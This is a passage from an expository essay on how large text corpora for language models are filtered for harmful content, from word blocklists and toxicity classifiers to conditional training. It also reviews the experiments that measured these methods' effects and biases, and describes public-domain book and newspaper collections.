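| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
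| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These figures describe the style of the pages, whose writers are unknown. The model that labelled the pages was trained on tweets, so it may make more mistakes on web pages. It assigned only 0.07% of C4 to African American English, about 260,000 pages, so a moderate number of mislabelled pornographic pages full of slang could inflate the 42%. But mislabelling seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without hostility, so it will remove more of their writing than other people's.

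Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists. They expected models trained on corpora filtered this way to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, a prediction that later experiments with trained models could test.

The list also missed harmful text that contains no listed word. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched C4 with a separate lexicon of offensive terms and found them in 0.01% of documents, while a classifier labeled 5.75% of documents toxic. The larger figure is probably too high, because one toxic sentence was enough to label a whole document toxic. If the classifier wrongly flagged three sentences in 1,000, it would flag about 6% of 20-sentence pages that contain nothing toxic.

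Word lists differ in what text they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on samples from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. C4's list mostly matched words from pornography. Another, derived from a hate speech database, mostly matched terms such as "slave", "blacks" and, strangely, "married to".

Some developers still use blocklists. *Fietje* (2024) describes a small Dutch model whose blocklist removed every document containing the word "zak", which can be an insult but is also the ordinary Dutch word for a bag. The paper acknowledges that the list is too strict and mentions plans to add other methods.

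### Filters that do not depend on single words

EleutherAI finished the Pile at the end of 2020 and made its main content decisions when it chose the sources. It left out a website of erotic stories and the records of the US Congress, the latter partly because of the racism in two centuries of speeches. It did little to remove harmful pages from the sources it kept. (Stranisci and Hardmeier report that EleutherAI used a profanity classifier to remove toxic text, but *What's In My Big Data?*, which also covers the Pile, identifies C4 as the only corpus it examined that had an explicit toxicity filter. EleutherAI seems to have used the classifier only to measure profanity.) Selecting sources instead of filtering pages avoids the errors that the C4 audit found, but the model trains on whatever abuse the chosen sources contain.

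In 2021 DeepMind filtered the web pages in MassiveText, the corpus for its Gopher model, with Google's SafeSearch, which hides explicit search results. DeepMind cited the C4 audit as its reason for avoiding word lists. SafeSearch combines many signals about a page, so it is less likely to reject a clinic's advice because of one word. But it mainly targets explicit material, so a politely worded racist essay could pass. Outsiders also can't inspect the system or run it on their own crawl. MassiveText still contained some text filtered with a blocklist, because DeepMind added a copy of C4 to it. The corpus's simple rules about length and repetition stayed in use longer than its content filter, and *MoganBert-TR* reports using rules of this kind in 2026.

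ROOTS, a 2022 corpus in 46 human languages, returned to word lists. BigScience, the international project behind it, removed crawled pages when the share of flagged words exceeded a threshold set for each language. One flagged word in a 1,000-word article is only 0.1% of the text, so a single match no longer removes a long page. The rule also keeps a long article that uses a slur once as an insult. It needs a separate list for each language, and the ROOTS lists concentrated on pornography, so other kinds of abuse could pass. As another safeguard, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, BigScience held events where people from different language communities chose websites worth including.

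Web-address blocklists are simpler and remain common. The University of Toulouse maintains one called UT1, which sorts millions of sites into categories such as adult content and gambling. RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, used UT1 to remove adult sites, and FineWeb did the same. Dolma 3 takes its list of banned words in web addresses from these two corpora. An address filter needs very little compute because it does not process the page's text. For the same reason, it removes harmless pages on a blocked site and keeps an abusive discussion on an ordinary one. Somebody also has to keep adding new sites to the list.

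### Classifiers trained on people's labels

The first Dolma corpus, from 2024, had a filter that did use the text. According to *Dolma* (2024), the Allen Institute trained two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for obscene material, on human-labelled online comments from a public dataset by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a similar classifier, which used 320,000 Jigsaw examples to imitate Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments.

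The second Dolma classifier was trained on angry, obscene comments, which are very different from most web pages, so it detects abusive language about sex but can miss an erotic story. The classifiers also had to work on many varieties of English. The Dolma team tested this by comparing how often the classifiers flagged comments in different countries' Reddit forums.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found another imbalance, between men and women. They counted sentences that named a real person and matched the names with public records of gender and birthplace. The Dolma hate classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men. This may be partly because many of the women whose mentions the filters removed are pornographic actors. A developer may want to remove such sentences, but doing so leaves less text about women in the corpus.

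Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. The profanity classifier that EleutherAI had used flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The institute's account of the Dolma 3 web pipeline mentions no toxicity classifier.

### Classifiers trained on a language model's labels

A newer approach is to have a large language model label a sample of pages, then train a smaller classifier on the labels. A prompt can describe distinctions that a word list cannot express. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) applied such a prompt to 3 million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and trained a classifier called HarmFormer on about 250,000 of them. For each of five types of harm, HarmFormer labels a page safe, toxic, or "topical", which means the page discusses the harm without promoting it.

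The third answer should keep a history of lynching or the clinic's advice from being flagged as harmful, but most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that reported on harm. Its test labels came from the language model, so the reported accuracy measures agreement with that model. If the model misjudges Victorian prose, for example, HarmFormer can repeat the error and the test will count it as correct.

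*Safety Pretraining* (2025) combined a language model with 7 billion parameters, which scored pages directly, and a much smaller classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by experts. The researchers also had harmful pages rewritten with an explanation of the harm, to keep the historical and scientific facts in them.

### What quality filters remove by accident

A quality classifier can change what a corpus contains even though it isn't trained to judge whether a text is harmful. It learns any difference between its good examples and ordinary web pages, including subject. The Dolma 3 classifier learned from explanations and chatbot answers, so it would probably score the clinic's page above song lyrics or a Victorian sermon. Ranking pages within each topic prevents the classifier from removing a whole subject, but a study guide can still outrank the novel it describes.

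Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two classifiers of this kind. One used Wikipedia articles as its good examples, and the other used pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women, although it was not designed to treat them differently.

The results suggest that the same side effect doesn't selectively remove abuse. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. (The paper's text implies a lower figure, 6.5%.) The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of all sentences but 31% of the flagged ones. In both cases, deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones. After the Reddit-based filter, the share of flagged sentences was about a quarter higher than before.

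The test covered only sentences that named people, and the filters used to flag them make many mistakes. Still, it doesn't support the idea that filtering for quality also filters for safety. A quality filter that prefers clear technical explanations, combined with a mixture rich in science, could even increase the share of text that explains how to do something dangerous.

### What it costs to process every page

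A practical argument for crude filters is that a corpus builder has to check tens of billions of pages, and only a filter that needs little compute can get through them all. This can be checked against the figures for Dolma 3.

All the steps in the table above took about 1,030 hours on rented servers and cost roughly $11,300. If that cost is divided by processing time, the address filter cost about $190 and the quality classifiers $2,800. If the classifiers ran only on pages that had survived the other steps, the $2,800 paid for scoring nearly 39 billion pages. This considerably weakens the case for C4's method, because a fastText classifier can also process everything at a price that hardly matters to anyone training a large model.

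The Dolma 3 team gave up some accuracy for speed by using fastText to classify pages by topic instead of an existing classifier with 140 million parameters. On a test sample, 89% of the pages fastText labelled as adult content were correctly labelled, but it found only 57.5% of all adult pages.

Using a large language model to classify the text would cost far more. *Olmo 3* reports that the institute's 7-billion-parameter model trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each graphics processor. Running a model on text takes about a third of the computation of training it on that text, so a model of that size could process perhaps 23,000 tokens per second. The 8.1 trillion tokens of web text left after deduplication would then take about 98,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is almost $200,000, about 70 times the cost of the quality classifiers.

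That would be nearly half the cost of pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model, which few developers would accept. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, it would be about an eighth. Developers could reduce the cost by having the large model read only the beginning of each page, or only the pages that a less expensive filter has flagged. Some developers now use the second method to look for dangerous biology.

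The Allen Institute already does something similar with about 156 million PDFs, though the web collection has about 60 times as many documents. To find private information such as identity numbers, the institute had a 12-billion-parameter language model read the first page of each PDF. A smaller model then identified the type of document, because a name and employer belong in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. The institute removed 4.9% of the PDFs based on the two models' output.

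Commercial developers also combine filters that need little compute with ones that need more. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for English and Chinese web pages up to October 2025. The pipeline blocks known malicious sites by address, identifies the language with fastText, and scores quality with fine-tuned language models. A separate classifier based on BERT checks for sensitive content. It is slower than fastText but takes word order into account.

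## The first experiments on filtering toxic text, 2021 to 2023

The audit of C4 examined the pages that a blocklist removes but did not measure how removing them affects a model. Between 2021 and 2023, four research teams studied this effect by training models on filtered text. A fifth tested whether common ways of making an existing model less toxic also made it worse at handling minority dialects.

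### Scoring a page by what could follow it

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the Canadian company Cohere used a language model's predictions to find hateful pages that a blocklist misses. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 366 GB of web text, then wrote four "trigger phrases" that expressed views they wanted to remove. One was a plain statement of white superiority, and another was "Antifa is anti-American."

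A program added each phrase to the opening of each page and calculated how probable the phrase was as a continuation:

log p(t | d) = Σ log p(tᵢ | d, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here d is the opening of the page and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the phrase. The model gives the Antifa phrase a fairly high probability after a rant about left-wing protesters and a very low one after a soup recipe. The score doesn't include the probability of the page itself. The filter removed a page if any of the four phrases scored above −4. This is presumably an average per token, since few whole sentences would reach e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The opening and the phrase together were limited to 384 tokens, so a long page that turned abusive halfway through would pass the filter.

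Eleven Cohere employees checked a sample of pages. In the top-scoring tenth, they judged 9.4% of the pages harmful and 83% harmless, and most of the others discussed or rebutted harmful views. They judged 0.7% of the remaining pages harmful. If the sample was representative, removing the top tenth would remove about 61% of the harmful pages. The team chose a higher threshold, which made the corpus only 3.7% smaller. Pages removed because of the Antifa phrase included a news report on Donald Trump's complaints about German cars and a newspaper's rules for reader comments. The filter seems to have removed political writing in general, some of it hateful.

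The team then trained 355-million-parameter models on the different corpora. They prompted each model with sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of web text, and scored 5,000 continuations with Perspective. The maximum toxicity was 0.93 for the unfiltered model, 0.88 with a blocklist alone and 0.78 with both the blocklist and the new filter. The filter didn't use Perspective, and most of the pages it removed had low Perspective scores, so the improvement can't come from choosing training data to suit the scorer, which is a problem in several later studies.

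On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model got 68.0% right, the blocklist model 62.2%, and the model trained with both filters 67.5%. That third model's corpus was the blocklisted one with more pages removed, and it's hard to see how removing more text could restore five points. The blocklist model may have come from an unlucky training run, in which case its toxicity score is also less reliable.

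### Using a toxicity classifier as the filter

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used Perspective to filter C4. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the whole corpus and others on what remained after removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. For comparison, they also filtered the output of a trained model. They used a separate classifier to check up to four continuations and returned the first one rated clean, or the least toxic one if none was.

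The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Filter | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Training data, 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Training data, 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Training data, 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output only | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
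| Training data, 0.05, and output | 22% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The rates look high because each prompt got 25 attempts. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the 44% in the top row would mean that about 2.3% of single continuations were toxic. Filtering the training data reduced toxic output, and stricter filters generally reduced it more. Filtering only the output worked better than the strictest data filter in every column and didn't require training a new model, but anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the output filter.

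The strictest data filter also reduced the model's quality. LAMBADA accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and loss on C4 rose to about that of an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Much of this damage was on the kind of text the filter targeted, with loss rising by 34% on the most toxic test documents and 7% on the least toxic. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller corpora. But they did not have a control model trained on a corpus with 78% of its documents removed at random, so the missing toxic text may account for only part of the damage.

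### Where people and the scorer disagreed

The team used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the results, so it also asked people to rate samples for toxicity. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each sample, and there were 300 samples for each method. Average human ratings fell largely in line with the automatic scores, so filtering did reduce toxicity as people perceive it.

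The disagreement was over continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. Human raters often agreed that the unfiltered model's were toxic, but after strong filtering, most were false positives. One reason is that a scorer's precision, like a filter's, falls as toxic text becomes rarer. Once most flags are wrong, a developer who keeps lowering the score is mostly training the model to avoid non-toxic text that the scorer flags by mistake.

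In this case it was often the word "gay", which occurred in 30% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Welbl and colleagues describe other limits too:

- A Perspective score estimates the probability that text is toxic, so a score of 0.9 does not mean worse abuse than 0.6.
- Perspective learned from comments in online forums, which differ from the output of a language model.
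- The standard test stops after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, and the fragment can happen to be an insult.

Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. The raters' agreement was only about 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Minority dialects and identities

A toxicity classifier makes more mistakes on some groups' language than on others'. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested how such mistakes carry over to OpenAI's GPT-2 medium. They tested four methods that change a finished model or its output, rather than filtering its pretraining data. All four relied on comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steered its predictions away from toxic text, and the last generated ten continuations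 and kept the least toxic.

The team measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets, including pairs with the same meaning in African American English and in white-aligned English. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on the white-aligned tweets but multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets containing words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at a very strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Few developers would use a setting that strong, but the gap also grew at milder ones.

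Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweet openings in each dialect with those from the original GPT-2. All the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the opening was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark harmless comments as toxic. Much real abuse also names the group it attacks, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. The labelled comments may be unrelated to the text the model is later used on.

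The DeepMind study found the same fault, as expected, in a pretraining filter based on similar labels. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. It also raised the loss more on African American English tweets, which the unfiltered model already predicted less well. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model predicted that text better than text about European Americans. These results support the prediction that Dodge and colleagues made after their audit of C4, although the DeepMind study filtered with a classifier.

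The automatic scores were also misleading about dialect. When the researchers prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective flagged a toxic continuation for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters saw no clear difference in toxicity between the two.

Loss has a blind spot of its own, which Welbl and colleagues demonstrate for filters on a model's output. Suppose a filter lets every possible text through with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then produces any text at least ε times as often as before, so for a text of n tokens:

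increase in loss per token ≤ −(1/n) · ln ε

If a badly biased filter blocks 99% of texts about actresses, ε is 0.01. The loss per token on a 100-token text then rises by at most 0.046, which looks negligible even though the model produces such texts far less often. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a model can be badly biased even when the gap is small.

### Producing toxic text and recognising it

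The DeepMind team found that filtering also made toxicity harder to detect. They had built a small toxicity classifier on the language model's internal representations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when they used the strictly filtered model. A model trained on little abusive text learns less about how to recognise abuse. This matters because companies also use language models to moderate content.

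Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, studied this effect in detail as part of a project that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used the Pile and a version of C4 without the blocklist, so that toxic pages were still there to remove. They scored the documents with Perspective and removed those above one of five thresholds. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

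To measure how well each model recognised toxic text, the researchers trained it further on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. They calculated the probability that the model gives a random toxic example a higher score than a random harmless one. The table shows percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4. General ability was measured by question answering.

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
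| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The trade-off is lopsided, since the 0.5 threshold cuts toxic generation by about a third but recognition by less than 2%. Even the large drop in recognition at 0.3 comes mostly from DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Toxigen, which covers subtle prejudice against minorities, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

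C4's original blocklist kept 79% of the text and reduced toxic generation by 25.6%, with the same loss of recognition as the 0.5 threshold. The classifier kept slightly less text but reduced toxic generation more. But on the Pile the two were about equally effective, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the classifier is better.

The recognition results are somewhat uncertain because the team trained each model only once. The paper's two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by as much as 1.9 points on one of the recognition tests, and most of the changes in the recognition column are smaller than that. Still, recognition fell steadily as the filter became stricter, on both the Pile and C4, and the DeepMind result is consistent with this.

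Longpre and colleagues recommend prioritizing a model's ability to recognize abuse during pretraining, since developers have other ways to stop a finished model from producing it. This is reasonable for a content moderation model. For a model released for anyone to modify, I expect the choice to depend more on how easily users can undo those later measures.

### Quality filters and books

Having less text probably does not explain the lower question-answering scores. In another of the team's experiments, a filter that kept only the 46% of C4 that a classifier rated highest for quality raised the average question-answering score by 0.7%, even though it removed more text than any of the toxicity filters.

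The quality filters also increased the models' toxic generation by 7% to 11%, depending on the threshold. The classifier had learned to give higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and selected websites, and books contain more profanity and sex than the other sources in the Pile. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than the rest. Stranisci and Hardmeier later found that a quality filter can increase the share of harmful sentences in a corpus, which is consistent with this result.

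The team also removed one type of source at a time from the Pile. Removing all the books reduced toxic generation by 6.2%, more than removing the web crawl, which was about four times as large. Removing the books also lowered recognition of toxic text by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic generation by 4.2%. Most of the books were pirated modern ones from Books3, so the experiment provides little evidence about old literature from Project Gutenberg.

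### Tagging toxic text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep toxic text in the corpus but label it, so that the model learns from it without producing it by default. This method is called conditional training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared it with filtering and several other methods.

They used Detoxify, an openly available classifier, to score each sentence. The reward R is minus the estimated probability that the sentence is toxic, so a higher reward means cleaner text. Training tries to make one of these quantities as large as possible:

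filtering: L(x) = log p(x) if the average of R over the document is above t, and 0 otherwise

conditional training: L(x) = log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cᵏ, xᵏ)

Here x is a document with k sentences, xⁱ is its i-th sentence, and t is a threshold. The tag cⁱ before xⁱ is "good" if R(xⁱ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise. Conditional training can tag one abusive sentence in an otherwise clean document, whereas filtering discards the whole document. When the model is used, the program puts the "good" tag at the start and the model continues from there.

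The method works because ordinary pretraining learns a mixture of both kinds of text:

p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad)

Conditional training teaches the model to distinguish non-toxic text from toxic text, and a tag selects the non-toxic kind during generation. The model still trains on the vocabulary, facts and grammar in the toxic sentences.

The experiments used models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Filtered runs repeated their remaining documents so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The ordinary model's unprompted output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Filtering produced the second-lowest toxicity, but it lowered the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, while conditional training did not.

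Tagging also worked better when it started earlier. In a parallel test on private information, the team scored the models on how much personal data they produced. The score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. Ngo and colleagues had found a much smaller advantage from starting early. After they trained their blocklist model further on the filtered corpus, its maximum toxicity was 0.80, almost as low as the 0.78 of a model trained on that corpus from scratch. The two teams used different methods and measures, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

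Conditional training did not make the models safe against deliberate attacks. The researchers had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output and improve them over ten rounds. The conditionally trained model did much better than the ordinary one, but its scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off. Releasing such a model is also risky, because a user who can insert the "bad" tag can ask for toxic text directly.

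Tags might remove the trade-off between producing and recognising toxic text, since the model does train on abuse. But Korbak and colleagues tested general language tasks and did not measure how well the models recognised toxicity.

### What the early experiments left open

None of the models in the early studies had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and none went through modern post-training. The studies show that a filtered base model produces less toxic text, but not whether filtering still makes a difference after a model has learned to refuse abusive requests. Post-training might achieve the same reduction without the filter, or it might work better on a model that already recognises abuse. At least one experiment from 2025 supports the second possibility.

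The studies also share a source of labels, Jigsaw. Three of them scored model output with Perspective, which Jigsaw developed, and Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw had published. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had used independent measures. Perspective has also changed over time, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so its scores from 2021 and 2023 may not be comparable.

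Some of the findings have held up within these limits. The 2023 experiments confirmed DeepMind's results that filtering makes a model generate less toxic text and makes it worse at recognizing such text. Google also reported good results from adding toxicity tags to only part of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a much larger model than the one in the original experiment.

The large loss of ability from filtering seems less general. DeepMind's model scored 15 points lower on LAMBADA because the filter discarded 78% of the documents. The milder filters of 2023 lowered question-answering scores by a few percent at most, and Korbak and colleagues found a serious loss of ability when they filtered for private information and code style, but not when they filtered for toxicity.

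## Large public-domain and openly licensed collections, 2024 to 2026

Most of the models in those early experiments trained on C4 or the Pile, and copyright covers most of the text in both. By 2024 this had become a practical problem. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists resources that disappeared after copyright complaints, including Books3, a Dutch language model called GEITje and a widely used set of mathematics problems. Nobody could fully repeat the experiments that depended on them. The New York Times had sued OpenAI, and many websites had begun to refuse AI companies' crawlers. According to a 2024 estimate, websites' terms of service restricted crawling of 45% of C4.

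Three authors also sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. The exception did not cover the permanent library of pirated books Anthropic had built, according to KTNV's *Book destruction draws ire*. Anthropic settled for up to $1.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Employees Are Literally Cutting the Bindings off Rare Books*. The settlement resolved claims about downloads from two online libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi (Fortune, 2026). Other courts may rule differently, but for now a developer could buy and scan books, or use books no longer under copyright.

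Old books also have the advantage that people wrote them. A growing part of the web is machine-written, though it's uncertain how much. Repeated training on such text can make a model's output worse and less varied, an effect called model collapse.

### Common Corpus and the Common Pile

PleIAs, a company in Paris, first released Common Corpus in March 2024. The version in the 2025 paper has just under 2 trillion tokens, including government records, scientific papers, code and a large collection of books and periodicals in more than 13 languages. About 2 million of the books came from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library. The corpus overlaps very little with ordinary web corpora. When the researchers checked the 1,000 largest websites in FineWeb, they found less than 2% of the pages in Common Corpus.

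For old books and newspapers, PleIAs generally relied on the libraries' statements that the works were in the public domain. Where it couldn't, it checked their status itself, using criteria such as the author's lifespan and the work's age. It then corrected OCR errors, removed personal information and filtered the historical texts for toxicity.

Kandpal and colleagues used stricter rules for the Common Pile, released in June 2025. It has 8 terabytes of English text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. The books include about 130,000 from the Library of Congress, as well as works published before 1929 that the Internet Archive scanned for other libraries.

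The team excluded a whole source if they weren't confident that its licence information came from the copyright owner. This ruled out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers known to list some licences incorrectly, and YouTube-Commons, a collection of video transcripts. They replaced YouTube-Commons with over 2,000 YouTube channels picked by hand. They also left out machine-written text, because it is unclear who may license the output of a model trained on copyrighted work.

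Common Corpus takes most of its scientific papers from OpenAlex. Kandpal and colleagues also criticise it for not keeping full licence information for every document, which makes errors harder to trace. Both corpora probably contain little recent fiction or journalism, since few authors or newspapers publish under open licences.

### The German Commons

*The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) started with the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus. Stricter rules on licences and quality reduced these to 70 billion. Adding newer versions of the sources and other collections brought the total to 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources.

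News makes up 47% of the text, and almost all of it comes from historical newspapers. Another 35% is cultural, mainly old books. Only 0.5% is scientific and 1.9% is legal, so a model trained on this corpus alone would learn far more about the German Empire than about modern chemistry.

The researchers used the Common Pile's definition of an open licence, but relied on the licences that data providers stated and did not audit them. They tried to limit the risk by using libraries, universities, government agencies and other established providers. Even so, 14.48 billion tokens, or 9.4% of the corpus, come from YouTube-Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues had rejected because they did not trust its licences.

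### One volume's path into Institutional Books

In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library, released 983,004 volumes from Harvard's collections. They contain 242 billion tokens, roughly 40 times the estimate given earlier for all of Project Gutenberg. This is still far less text than a commercial model is trained on. Meta, for example, has said that it trained a recent model on more than 30 trillion tokens (Fortune, 2025).

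Google scanned Harvard's books in a project that began in 2006, and *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team retrieved the scans from Google's servers. For each volume, the team downloaded an encrypted archive with the page images, the OCR text and the catalogue record. The paper gives the record of an 1848 treatise on three-dimensional geometry by J. Hymers as an example. Google listed 1,075,899 volumes, but the team could not retrieve 70,922 of them, perhaps because nobody had ever scanned them.

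**Rights.** The team looked up each volume's barcode in the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library that keeps copies of the same scans. It accepted three statuses: public domain, public domain in the United States only, and CC0, a declaration that the owner gives up all rights. HathiTrust listed 16,902 volumes as under copyright, and 75,353 had no known status. Finally, the team dropped volumes with fewer than 100 tokens of text. A book from 1848 should pass easily.

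The team used the text from Google's OCR. Google's quality score for it averages 88 out of 100, as does the score from a separate program. But the two scores differ by about 10 points for books from the 18th and 20th centuries, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Ordinary prose is mostly readable. Tables, graphs and sheet music often come out as jumbled fragments, and Hymers's equations may be jumbled too.

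**Duplicates.** A library may own several printings of one book, whose OCR texts differ slightly. To find them, the program uses a method called Simhash. It divides the text into overlapping sequences of seven characters and turns each into a string of ones and zeros. The sequences then vote on every position of a short fingerprint:

bit j = 1 if Σᵢ vᵢⱼ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here vᵢⱼ is +1 if sequence i has a one at position j, and −1 if it has a zero. A few misread letters change only a few of the many thousands of votes, so the fingerprint usually stays the same. The team grouped volumes with identical fingerprints, then rejected matches whose languages differed or whose lengths differed by 15% or more. This left 41,366 surplus copies, about 4% of the collection.

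In a manual check of 100 groups of flagged duplicates, precision was 97%. Recall is unknown, and the method misses any pair whose fingerprints differ by even one bit because of OCR errors. The team listed the duplicates but did not delete them, so developers have to decide whether to train on every copy.

**Language.** Another program guesses the language of each passage (up to 768 characters) from its three-letter combinations. English accounts for 44% of the tokens, German for 17% and French for 14%. Checking individual passages corrects some catalogue errors. One volume labelled as Latin turned out to be about 61% French and 38% Latin, apparently a translation printed with the original. The program detected 379 languages, though some of the rarest may be OCR errors.

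Only 43% of the volumes had any subject heading, so the researchers trained a small classifier to assign volumes to one of 20 broad subjects. It does not receive the book's text. For Hymers's treatise, it receives the title, author, year and language, which should be enough to suggest science. Its choices agreed with the existing subject headings on 97.8% of 1,000 test records, but it may do worse on books that librarians never classified. It labeled 34,571 volumes "medicine", a category that covers both a surgeon's manual and a tract on racial hygiene.

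**Clean-up.** OCR text keeps the line breaks and hyphens of the printed page, and mixes page numbers into the sentences. A language model labelled 235,168 sample lines by type, such as paragraph text, heading or page number. The team trained a tiny classifier on these labels, and its predictions matched them 71% of the time. They then used the predictions and simple rules to rebuild the paragraphs. This took five days on a single Apple chip for about 860,000 volumes in the five most common languages.

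The clean-up made sentences easier to separate but left many page numbers in place. The classifier found only 7 million page numbers in about 335 million pages. The dataset includes the original and the cleaned text, so a developer can repeat the clean-up with a better program.

*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, which appeared in August 2026. It leaves out page numbers, headings that recur at the top of pages, and repeated scans of the same page within a volume. It also labels title pages, forewords and indexes, and marks repeated paragraphs across the whole collection. It has 217 billion tokens, 10% fewer than the first version.

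The researchers labeled most material instead of deleting it because methods used on web corpora work poorly on books. Keeping only English text would discard about half of the collection, and removing every repeated passage would leave gaps in the books. Developers had already used the 2025 release to train models on only old text. One of these models, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1913, with 97.7% of the tokens coming from Harvard's books.

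### Reading old newspapers

Newspapers are harder to process than books because OCR software often fails to recognise the columns and can join part of an article to part of an unrelated advertisement. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Boston Public Library on 1,473,635 scans of newspapers from 1795 to 1930. The team first cut each scan into separate items, such as an article with its headline or a single advertisement.

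To teach an image model to do this, the team marked 47,485 boxes on 1,020 scans. On a held-out portion of these scans, the model found 91% of the items, and 93% of the boxes it drew were correct. The model produced 83.1 million items from the full collection, an average of 56 per scan.

Two programs then read each item. Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, recognises the printed characters, while dots.mocr, a 3-billion-parameter model, generates text from an image of the item. The model produced 16.3 billion tokens, compared with Tesseract's 14.7 billion, because it reads crowded or damaged print better. But it can also get stuck repeating a word, or invent text. In one damaged advertisement, Tesseract turned "Storage-Rooms" into "Ste age Revs s", while an earlier version of the model restored the correct words. Such restorations are guesses, and a quality filter that can catch garbled letters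 would miss a wrong guess that reads plausibly.

The researchers estimate that the most advanced commercial models would have cost $250,000 to $800,000 for the same job, so they used small models on their own hardware. At those prices, redoing the OCR for Harvard's books would cost roughly $4 million to $12 million. Old OCR and its errors are therefore likely to remain in training data for some time.

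The table compares the five collections.

| Collection | Released | Size | Main contents | Basis for the rights claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Corpus | March 2024 | 2 trillion tokens | Government records, old books and periodicals, science, code | Libraries' statements and PleIAs's own checks |
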